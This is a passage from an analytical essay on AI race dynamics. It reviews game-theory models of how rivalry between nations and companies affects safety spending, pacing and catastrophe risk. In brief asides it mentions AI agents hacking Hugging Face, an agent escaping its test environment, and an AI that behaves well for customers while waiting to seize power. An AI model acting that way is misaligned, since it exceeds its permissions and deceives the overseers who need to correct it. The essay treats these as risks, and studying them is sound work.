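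The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. But Transformer argues that these companies invest far less than their American competitors. It notes that Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is rough, since Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses.

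Low spending could also mean that Chinese companies can't race rather than that they don't want to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for companies with fewer advanced chips and less money. With more of both, they might change their plans. Even with these limits, the best models from Moonshot and Alibaba were only about four or five months behind the leader in August 2026. For an American who fears that China will build AGI first, the companies' models therefore matter as much as the government's plans.

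Some observers, such as the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), think there are two real races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. Ferguson calls both "barely controlled". Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. A secret Chinese project is also possible, though a large one would be hard to hide.

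After Amodei and other American executives called for slower AI development in September 2026, China described their appeals as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that such talk and "malicious competition" would disrupt global cooperation on AI. President Trump, who said "Whoever wins AI, wins", also rejected a slowdown because he thought it would let China catch up.

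Amodei's appeal gave Beijing a reason to object, since he also said in it that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. China has less to gain from a slowdown that keeps the United States in front. In the worked example with catastrophe at −100, if mutual restraint were worth 30 to China instead of 50, China would prefer restraint only when the chance of catastrophe was above 35%, compared with 25% under an equal deal.

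Guo didn't say that China was racing, and the Chinese government has shown some interest in shared rules. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a plan that called for safe and controllable AI and for global technical standards. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see strong Chinese interest in cooperating on AI's risks, including with the United States. But a government can easily call for cooperation. There is fairly good evidence that China hasn't started a national race to AGI, but much weaker evidence that it would accept limits on its own companies.

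### The cost of trusting the wrong rival

In a social media post quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hunter Ash argues that even if China probably isn't racing, a country that relied on this and was wrong might have no chance to correct its mistake. Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate, Ash argues, but a country that had given up on AGI couldn't respond by building its own after a rival secretly switched one on. Aschenbrenner similarly argued in 2024 that an agreement would be unstable because a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up.

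The essay replies that how bad losing would be doesn't appear in the formula for q*, so it can't by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but how bad losing would be does affect how much each side needs to trust the other. Suppose, in the essay's model, that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and that the chance of losing control is 20%. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do so. If losing is as bad as catastrophe, that threshold rises to 80%. Ash's argument therefore shows that countries may need strong evidence that their rivals will hold back before they can safely stop, but not that they have to race.

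Racing against a rival who would have held back could be as irreversible a mistake as holding back while a rival races. The country that races creates an avoidable danger, and if it loses control of its AI, it can't undo the loss. Someone who considers only the mistake of holding back will always find a reason to race. Better monitoring would reduce the chance of both mistakes.

Trust is harder to achieve when there are more competitors. If a developer has four rivals and each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is only about 66%. A developer that needed to be 80% sure could therefore trust each rival separately but not all four together. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the real race to AGI is the one among American companies, where this problem is worst. But those companies are subject to American law, so one government could require them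 all to hold back, whereas no authority could require the same of the United States and China.

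## Whether rivalry makes developers spend less on safety

In the payoff tables of the last section, each side either races or holds back. Real developers also decide how much time and computing power to spend on safety while they compete. Several formal models let each competitor choose its level of safety, and show how that level could change with the number of rivals and what they know about each other. The numbers in these models are illustrative and don't measure real risk.

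### A race in which precautions cost speed

Much of this work starts from a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and four quantities describe the race:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
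- e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Teams therefore don't care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e is 1.

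The size of µ, the maximum capability, determines how much skipping precautions improves a team's chance of winning. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 point to its score. An extra point seldom changes the result if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but if they range only from 0 to 0.5, it guarantees victory over any team that takes full precautions.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. The n teams are all in the same position, so they all choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team then cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

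Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the expected gain is ε × se/µ. But if the team wins, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. It already had a 1/n chance of winning, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

This applies when µ is below en. When µ is higher, the loss exceeds the gain even at full safety, so every team takes full precautions. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

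With e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk is 60%. The gain from a small cut in safety is the same in both races, but the loss is smaller with five teams because a team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and with four rivals it probably won't.

### Why more information can raise the risk

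Armstrong and colleagues next suppose that each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Its best choice is then

s = c/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, a team's safety level is half its capability. A weak team is unlikely to win, so it will rarely suffer for its own carelessness, and it cuts a lot. A strong team cuts less, but it still has to worry that a weaker one will overtake it by taking fewer precautions.

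The most capable team always wins in this case. Its average capability is µn/(n + 1), where µn means µ times n. When µ is no higher than en − e + 1, the risk of disaster is therefore

1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

For higher values of µ, it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).

If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, ∆. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just below s − ∆. Its expected payoff would then be about s − ∆ if it overtook the leader and s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. These are equal when s = ∆/e, so if the leader were any safer than that, the second team would do better by overtaking it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk is 70%. If the top two teams are equally capable, ∆ is 0 and the winner takes no precautions.

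Averaging over every possible lead gives the overall risk:

- When µ is below e, it is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).
- When µ is e or more, it is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

The table applies these formulas with µ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
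| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capability take full precautions, because each has an even chance of winning and would then suffer the consequences of its own carelessness. More information can't make them any safer, but a team becomes less careful if it finds out that it is weak, or that its rival is so close that a small cut in precautions would decide the race.

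In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, but private information can be riskier than public information. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public.

"Racing to the Precipice" suggested in 2013 that AI researchers were close to the case with no information, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is less true of today's leading companies, which can compare their models on public tests within days of a release. They still know little about one another's unreleased models.

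In the table, halving enmity cuts the risk for five teams with no information from 60% to 20%, because teams have less reason to fear coming second. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that competitors could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. A windfall clause, under which AI companies agree in advance to share any enormous profits, might also reduce it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this idea with a version of the same model.

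### Races in which a small lead doesn't settle the result

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. They call a race more decisive if a small lead in performance gives a greater chance of winning, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

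One common formula for this kind of contest gives a team that is d points ahead a winning chance of

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and almost 100% when m is 100.

Two teams that know they are equally capable, with e = 1, take no precautions when the highest score always wins. Under this formula, however, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by εm/4. Winning is worth s, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by ε × sm/4, while the extra danger lowers it by ε/2. The two effects balance when s = 2/m. If m is 4, each team's safety level is 0.5, and if m is 2 or less, both take full precautions.

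How decisive a race is also affects whether information about rivals is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states may compete less if they learn they are far apart, and harder if they learn they are close. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they concluded that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, most competitors respond to public information by taking more care, because cutting corners improves their chances of winning by less.

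The exception in the draft is competitors that are close in capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in late 2026. The lead changed often that year, which suggests that a small lead doesn't yet decide much, but these companies may still be close enough for information about their rivals to make them hurry.

This is a weak argument for secrecy about safety, however, because the information in these models concerns capability. A company may hurry if it learns that a rival has a stronger system, but it has less reason to skip its own tests if it learns that the rival is still running a full set. Regulators could require developers to publish their safety practices and test results without making them disclose how close their next system is to completion.

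A large lead doesn't always make a race safe, either. The leader may be able to take more care, but the follower may deploy the technology before learning how to reduce its risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyzes when states do this, finds that a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable holds off unless it catches up. The greater worry is therefore a follower that is both capable and very hostile to the leader.

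### Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous

In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams raise the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

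In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds a different reason why more competitors could make a race safer. In the model, players choose how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but also more likely to exceed an unknown limit and cause a catastrophe for everyone. The least careful player's choice determines the risk, whether or not that player wins.

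A player that is more careful than its rivals therefore gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the players settle on equally loose restrictions, even if most of them fear a catastrophe far more than the most reckless player does. Total recklessness is always an equilibrium, though not necessarily the only one.

The safest level that the players can sustain depends on how many there are. Let N be the number of players, and let π be how much the most reckless player values winning, on a scale where avoiding catastrophe is worth 1. Suppose that a player's chance of winning is proportional to the power of its technology, and that the chance of catastrophe, x, is proportional to the power of the most dangerous one. Polborn's condition then becomes

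x/(1 − x) = π(N − 1)/(N(N + π)).

If π is 0.5, the risk is about 9% with two players, 7% with five and 4% with ten. With more players, making a technology slightly more powerful is less likely to change who wins, but it endangers everyone just as much. A single developer with no rivals would choose a safe level.

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can, so a team with four equal rivals has an 80% chance that its own carelessness won't matter. In Polborn's model, a team's carelessness matters even if it loses. Polborn's assumption seems closer to the position of today's leading companies, since several of them run powerful systems at once and any of those systems could do harm. OpenAI's agents, for example, did not have to be the best in the world to hack Hugging Face.

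But Polborn's result about the number of players also requires the most reckless player to value winning less than it fears catastrophe. If π is 10, the formula gives a risk of 29% with two players and 35% with five. Someone who expects AGI to bring permanent control of the world, or who doesn't believe in the danger, might well have a π that high.

The players also need to agree on the odds of a catastrophe. Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, said he would stop if the chance were above about three in a million, and that the calculations came out just below that. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the main danger was that the calculations were wrong. A later hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its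 designers had misjudged one ingredient of the fuel. If developers disagree about the danger of AI, the others may speed up to match the most optimistic one.

In a 2022 draft, Emery and colleagues model a case between a disaster that only the winner can cause and one that depends entirely on the least careful developer. The risk in their model depends on a weighted sum of every developer's safety. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the losers' safety counts for more, partly because losers tend to be weaker competitors who cut more corners. Each competitor can also leave safety to the others, as countries do with carbon emissions. They contrast this with building a dyke, where nobody can rely on a neighbor's wall because one low stretch can flood everyone.

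### Why extra resources can help or hurt

Polborn and two other economists later reached a less reassuring conclusion about the number of competitors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

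Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts more of those resources toward speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and it is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that "the more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes".

The model also has a critical number of companies, below which a company expects to benefit from achieving AGI. Above that number, the expected value is negative, but companies race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls a similar set of conditions the "suicide region".

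Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner on average. It also makes AGI safer when it arrives if there are fewer companies than the critical number, but more dangerous if there are more.

A simplified race, which isn't the economists' own model, shows how this reversal can happen. Suppose the chance that a company's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of resources it spends on speed. A safe victory is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1 to everyone. Companies value results 5% less for each year they have to wait. If a company spends a share x on speed and each of its N − 1 rivals spends y, its expected payoff is

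[x(1 − 2x) − (N − 1)y²]/[k + x + (N − 1)y].

The first term in the numerator is what the company can expect to gain from its own AGI, and the second is the damage it can expect from its rivals' AGI. The denominator accounts for waiting, and k is smaller when companies have more resources. The table gives the chance of catastrophe when each company makes its best choice. In the poor industry, AGI would take ten years on average if every company spent all its resources on speed. The rich industry has ten times the resources, so AGI would take one year on average.

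| Number of companies | Poor industry | Rich industry |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20.7% | 11.6% |
| **2** | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| **3** | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| **5** | 26.0% | 27.8% |

In both industries, the risk rises with the number of companies. Extra resources lower it when there are one or two companies, don't change it when there are three, and raise it when there are five.

When there are two companies, each expects to gain from AGI on balance, so it loses by waiting. More resources shorten the wait, which lets each company put a larger share into safety. With five companies, each expects AGI to do it more harm than good and would benefit from a delay. But when all five are rich, one company can't delay AGI by much by slowing down, so it has less reason to try. Each of the five rich companies expects a payoff of −0.11, but one that dropped out would expect −0.23.

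Limiting computing power may not always make AGI safer. A limit would delay AGI, but two companies left with fewer resources might spend a smaller share of them on safety. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support that gives the remaining ones enough resources to work on both safety and new capabilities.

The results about splitting up an industry assume its total resources are fixed. But a new AI company brings in investors, some of whom wouldn't have given the same money to its rivals, so it could increase total spending on both speed and safety. Gan finds that extra labs can add to total danger even if each devotes a smaller share of its computing power to research.

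A careful newcomer may affect the race differently from an ordinary competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project could improve the outcome in some circumstances. UChicago Harris says it would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to take more care. Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own participation. But governments can tell a public project to put safety ahead of winning, while a company whose shareholders want it to win may behave more like an ordinary competitor.

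A company that convincingly commits to going slower can also lead its rivals to slow down, which may benefit the whole group. Armstrong and colleagues' model contains a similar effect, since a team with a more careful rival is more likely to win and therefore more likely to suffer from its own carelessness. The commitment has to be believable because, in both models, the company would do better by secretly speeding up once its rivals had slowed down.

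Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may support regulation because rules that bind them all remove the pressure to sacrifice safety. If so, a company's support for a rule is weak evidence that it is unusually public-spirited, because a selfish company in a dangerous race would want the rule too.

### When rules against cutting corners help

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when society would be better off if developers had to follow safety rules. In their model, a race consists of many rounds. Careful developers pay for precautions and advance at normal speed, while careless ones skip them and move faster. Each round brings a small benefit to whoever finishes it first, and the last round brings a large prize. Careless developers risk losing everything in a setback and being caught breaking the rules.

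Developers in this model copy strategies that seem to work well and occasionally try something new, rather than calculating their best choice. Some are conditional players, who start carefully and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round.

When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than anything earned along the way. The results then depend on how fast careless developers move, v, and on the chance that they suffer a setback, p. If careful developers move at a speed of 1 and a careful winner earns 1 per unit of time, the payoffs are roughly:

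- Two careful developers get 0.5 each.
- A careless developer racing a careful one gets v(1 − p), and the careful one gets nothing.
- Two careless developers get v(1 − p)/2 each.

Developers are better off all being careful than all being careless when 0.5 is more than v(1 − p)/2, that is, when p is above 1 − 1/v. But careful behavior spreads only if it also does better on average against an even mix of careful and careless rivals. A careful developer averages 0.25 against that mix and a careless one averages 0.75 × v(1 − p), so careful behavior spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

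If careless developers move one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%.

| Chance of a setback | Better for the developers as a group | What spreads | Effect of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 33%** | Haste | Haste | Harmful |
| **33% to 78%** | Care | Haste | Helpful |
| **Above 78%** | Care | Care | Little or none |

Developers in the middle row may face either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. At a 70% chance of a setback, a careless developer gets only 0.45 against a careful one, so both would be content to stay careful if each trusted the other. But a careful developer gets nothing against a careless rival, and fear of that outcome is enough to make carelessness spread. A rule requiring care could help, even though no developer would want to break it once everyone was following it.

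If the final prize is far off, steady earnings along the way matter more, and careful and conditional players do better. Han and colleagues argue that developers may then be too careful for the good of the group, and that society should sometimes encourage them to take risks. Today's AI companies don't fit neatly into either case, because they already earn a lot from their current models, but some of their leaders expect AGI soon and think it will be worth far more.

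The model is a poor guide to catastrophes because it measures social welfare by the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues find similar results when developers share the damage from a setback, but this still doesn't count harm to the public. In the example, haste scores better on this measure even at a 30% chance of disaster. That may be reasonable if the disaster is a failed product that ruins its maker, but not if it kills people who had no part in the race.

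The result depends on careless developers moving faster and on the winner of a short race taking nearly everything. Letting players respond to each other makes little difference, since adding players who do so to a short race leaves the thresholds unchanged. Real people may respond more strongly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a player's position in the race and the opponent's behavior both seemed to matter.

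Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, assume that teams choose their safety levels once. Teams therefore cannot punish a rival who cuts corners, or slow down after taking the lead, as the leader may do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This assumption may make restraint look harder than it is for companies that watch each other for years.

### When safety also makes a better product

All these models assume that safety reduces speed or power. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* states this explicitly, on the grounds that higher safety standards are costly and so slow developers down. Without this assumption, rivalry would give a developer no reason to cut safety.

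A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much depends on this. Let a team's score be c − ks instead of c − s, where k is the amount of speed that precautions cost. With no information, the safety level becomes

s = µ/(ken),

again up to a maximum of 1. For five teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 60% when k is 1. It falls to 20% when k is 0.5, and to zero when k is 0.4 or less. If precautions improve the product enough to make k negative, a team that cuts safety also falls behind, and competition encourages care.

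Some safety work, such as training an AI model to follow instructions, seems to help developers compete. Emery and colleagues' draft describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety investment and research progress complement each other. Rivalry can still be dangerous in that model, because when enmity is high, a larger gap between competitors raises the risk of disaster.

But k probably differs between precautions. Protecting a model's weights from foreign spies costs money and slows down researchers, and most customers would never notice the protection. Giving outside experts three months to test a finished model delays its release by that long. A company under competitive pressure could therefore increase its total safety budget while neglecting precautions like these.

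Suppose a company without rivals would spend $50 million on safety work that customers value and $50 million on work that only helps prevent catastrophes. With rivals, it would spend $90 million on the first and $30 million on the second. Its total safety budget would be 20% larger, but the part that customers won't pay for would be 40% smaller.

Whether the company has become more dangerous depends on how much its commercially useful safety work also protects against catastrophe. An agent that breaks out of its test environment is a bad product as well as a threat, so companies have a commercial reason to fix that problem. They have much less reason to look for an AI system that behaves well for customers but would seize power if it had the chance, because nobody would complain about such a system until it was too late to stop it.

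## Whether slower development lowers the risk, and whether rivals can sustain it

In most of the models in the last section, developers choose their safety level once. But a slowdown lasts for months or years, during which safety research continues and rivals respond. It lowers the risk if researchers learn enough in the extra time, but developers may abandon it if they would gain enough by speeding up again.

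### What a month of delay is worth

Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The hazard at any moment is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the level of capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h(F), is the state risk of having AI that capable in use. The second term is the step risk of making AI more capable, which grows with the speed of progress. A pause removes the step risk at once. The state risk remains, but it shrinks as researchers learn more about safety.

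In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. The model's numbers, including this one, are illustrative and don't measure real risk.

Slowing down means that researchers know more about controlling AI when it reaches each level of capability, but also that the world spends longer exposed to each level. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month". A takeoff at racing speed has a total hazard of 1.39, which means a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month's delay subtracts 0.108 from this total through extra knowledge and adds 0.026 through longer exposure, a net reduction of about 0.083 after rounding. That lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 73%.

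Taking an extra month can also increase risk. If AI is equally dangerous at every level of capability, and making it more capable adds no danger of its own, the hazard on any date depends only on what researchers have learned by that date. Slower development then only adds dangerous months at the end. Slowing down also adds risk in the main scenario whenever safety research produces no new knowledge.

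The case for delay therefore depends on how fast researchers learn at each stage of the takeoff. Gan assumes they learn at the same rate however capable the AI is. If they learn much faster with more advanced systems, as sceptics of pacing believe, a month's delay early on is worth less than the model implies, and a month near the end is worth more.

### Three racing companies and a common rule

A company that finishes the takeoff a month sooner also receives its profits sooner, which raises its expected payoff by 0.25% at a discount rate of 3% a year. It also becomes more likely to win a commercial prize that makes up half the industry's value. In Gan's scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against each rival by about 2.5, so the better chance of winning adds another 2.5% for each month gained, for a total of 2.75%.

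With three companies, each produces a third of the hazard. If one of them delays by a month, total hazard falls by only a third of the value of a month. The company will accept the delay only if that third is at least 2.75%, so the full value of a month must be at least 8.25%. The general formula for this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

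A rule that slows every company equally doesn't change who wins, and it reduces the hazard from all of them. As a group, the companies would gain from each extra month of delay as long as that month was worth more than 0.25%. The table shows the results for three companies.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
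| **Racing, but each company bears the full cost of the danger it adds** | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| **Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule with at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is close to a pause at first, but capability research picks up later because each company's computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06% of a company's computing power is more than all it had at the start. The scenario therefore assumes that companies keep buying chips rapidly for almost six years while using nearly all of them to serve customers.

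Gan also tries to work out how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize and how much from companies sharing the hazard, but the answer depends on which is removed first. If the contest is removed first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If companies are first made to bear all the harm they risk causing, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

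The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The contest makes a month's head start worth 2.5%, and sharing the hazard turns that into 7.5% of the hurdle. Each force's contribution therefore has no single correct value, but in this scenario a policy that removed either force would greatly reduce the risk.

Racing reduces the benefit of better safety research. If researchers learned 25% faster and companies kept their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies would respond by putting 61% of their computing power into capability instead of 50%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. If racing companies raised safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25%, the risk would still be about 54%, compared with 4% for companies that devoted the same share to safety under a common rule. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers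 safety audits but not speed, to leave the pressure to race unchanged.

### What one company can achieve alone

If one of the three companies follows the common rule and the others don't have to, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to all three.

Most of that improvement comes from the restrained company, which had contributed a third of the hazard and now adds almost none. Even if its rivals changed nothing, the risk would fall to about 61%. The rest comes from the rivals, which cut their capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. With one fewer competitor, each rival is more likely to win, so it gains less from extra speed and has more to lose in a catastrophe.

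When N companies are level and one of them slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each company keeps if it survives. That means more than three times as much with three companies and more than 15 times as much with five. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. One company's restraint is therefore more likely to backfire when there are more companies.

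### Where the 75% comes from

The 18-month takeoff, the three companies and the 75% risk come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published in August 2026. The group gives the figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard AI is to align. In its example, independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits that risk, which lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

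For three companies, the group translates that target into an average risk of about 1% a month, which it admits is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

To calculate how fast safety researchers learn, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. But the AI Futures Project's 40% figure describes a system that would also push companies toward safer designs, closer monitoring and plans for dealing with a misbehaving model. Some of the reduction Gan attributes to extra time may come from those measures, in which case a pause alone would lower the risk by less.

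The speed of the race is also an assumption of the model, not a prediction. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The contest looks important partly because of this assumption. Comparing racing with the common rule is more informative than either figure alone, because both figures use the same assumptions about danger and learning.

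The results also depend on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff would be. Gan repeats the analysis assuming a 25% risk, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%. Removing the contest now closes less of the gap, 69% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second.

### Where the calculations break down

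If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, Gan can't find any strength of contest that makes companies spend exactly half their computing power on capability. At a full-speed risk of 10%, for example, a month of delay is worth only 0.63% when companies spend half. With three companies, discounting and the shared hazard mean that a month of delay must be worth 0.75% to justify waiting, so the companies would spend more than half on capability even without a contest.

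This matters because surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%. Those figures aren't directly comparable, since they don't assume a full-speed takeoff, but a developer who put the risk of such a takeoff in a similar range would have reason to go full speed even without rivals. The common rule could still help. Its hurdle is only 0.25%, so the companies would benefit from slowing down together at 10% risk, and slightly at 5%.

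The calculation also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because the same danger is then concentrated in less time and each extra month of exposure adds more risk. In a nine-month takeoff, the longer exposure from a month's delay at racing speed adds 6.4% to the total hazard, instead of 2.6%, while extra knowledge still removes only about 11%. A company whose rivals spend half their computing power on capability would then do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could. If Gan leaves the contest as strong as in the main scenario, all three companies put 95% into capability and finish in seven months, with a 77% risk of catastrophe.

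The model also can't reproduce the assumed speed of the race if we assume that a year's pause would leave the risk above 49%, or that more than 79% of the hazard comes from using AI rather than from making it more capable. This doesn't show that competition has stopped mattering.

Even where the calculations work, the common rule is only the best rule for the companies. Their payoffs leave out the people a catastrophe would kill, which is a reason to go slower than the rule prescribes. They also leave out patients who might die waiting for cures, which Bostrom considers a reason to go faster.

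### When two rivals can hold each other back

In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to follow the common rule would collapse because each company would gain by breaking it. But companies in this model choose a speed once and can't change it, so they can't respond when a rival cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time.

Each firm's speed ranges from 0 to 1, and safety research moves a "safety threshold" forward at a fixed speed g, less than 1. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ.

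Suppose both firms start at the threshold. If they both pace, advancing at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. With a discount rate of r, each dollar of current profit is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster could end them at any time. A constant hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so each dollar of current profit is worth

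1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

The firms do better by pacing when the first denominator is smaller, which means

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth firms give up when both slow from full speed to g. Firms do better by pacing than by racing when the danger of racing is greater than that loss. If the danger is below this cutoff, no agreement to pace forever can last, because a firm that broke it would face the same danger as in a mutual race and earn at least as much.

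A second cutoff determines whether a firm should race against a rival that will certainly keep racing. Take a firm at the threshold with a small lead. If it slows to g, its own progress adds gα to its profit growth instead of α. The rival's progress costs it β either way. By slowing down, it avoids all danger until the rival catches up, so it gains by doing so when

λ > (1 − g)α.

This cutoff is higher because the firm gives up growth without restraint from its rival in return. A race is no longer an equilibrium above this cutoff. In an invented example, α is 20% a year, β is 10% and g is one half.

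| Hazard above the safety threshold | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| **Below 5% a year** | Racing |
| **5% to 10% a year** | Racing or pacing |
| **Above 10% a year** | Pacing |

If safety research moved at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would drop to 2% and 4%, because pacing would mean giving up less growth. If AI profits responded to progress five times as strongly, the cutoffs would rise to 25% and 50%, so it would take far more danger to restrain firms during a boom.

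Faster safety research helps less if the hazard starts at zero and grows as AI moves further ahead of the threshold. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as AI development, because the hazard rises so slowly.

### Why both firms can want to pace and still race

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like an assurance game: both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and starts racing again once the rival has caught up. It ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to deter a firm that doesn't expect its rival to slow down too.

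Fudenberg and Koh show that a threat can sustain restraint in this region. Both firms pace until one breaks the pattern, and then both race forever. The threat works only because the firms can always tell whether a rival has cheated. With real monitoring, someone might mistake an unusual training run for cheating, and the rule would turn that mistake into a permanent race.

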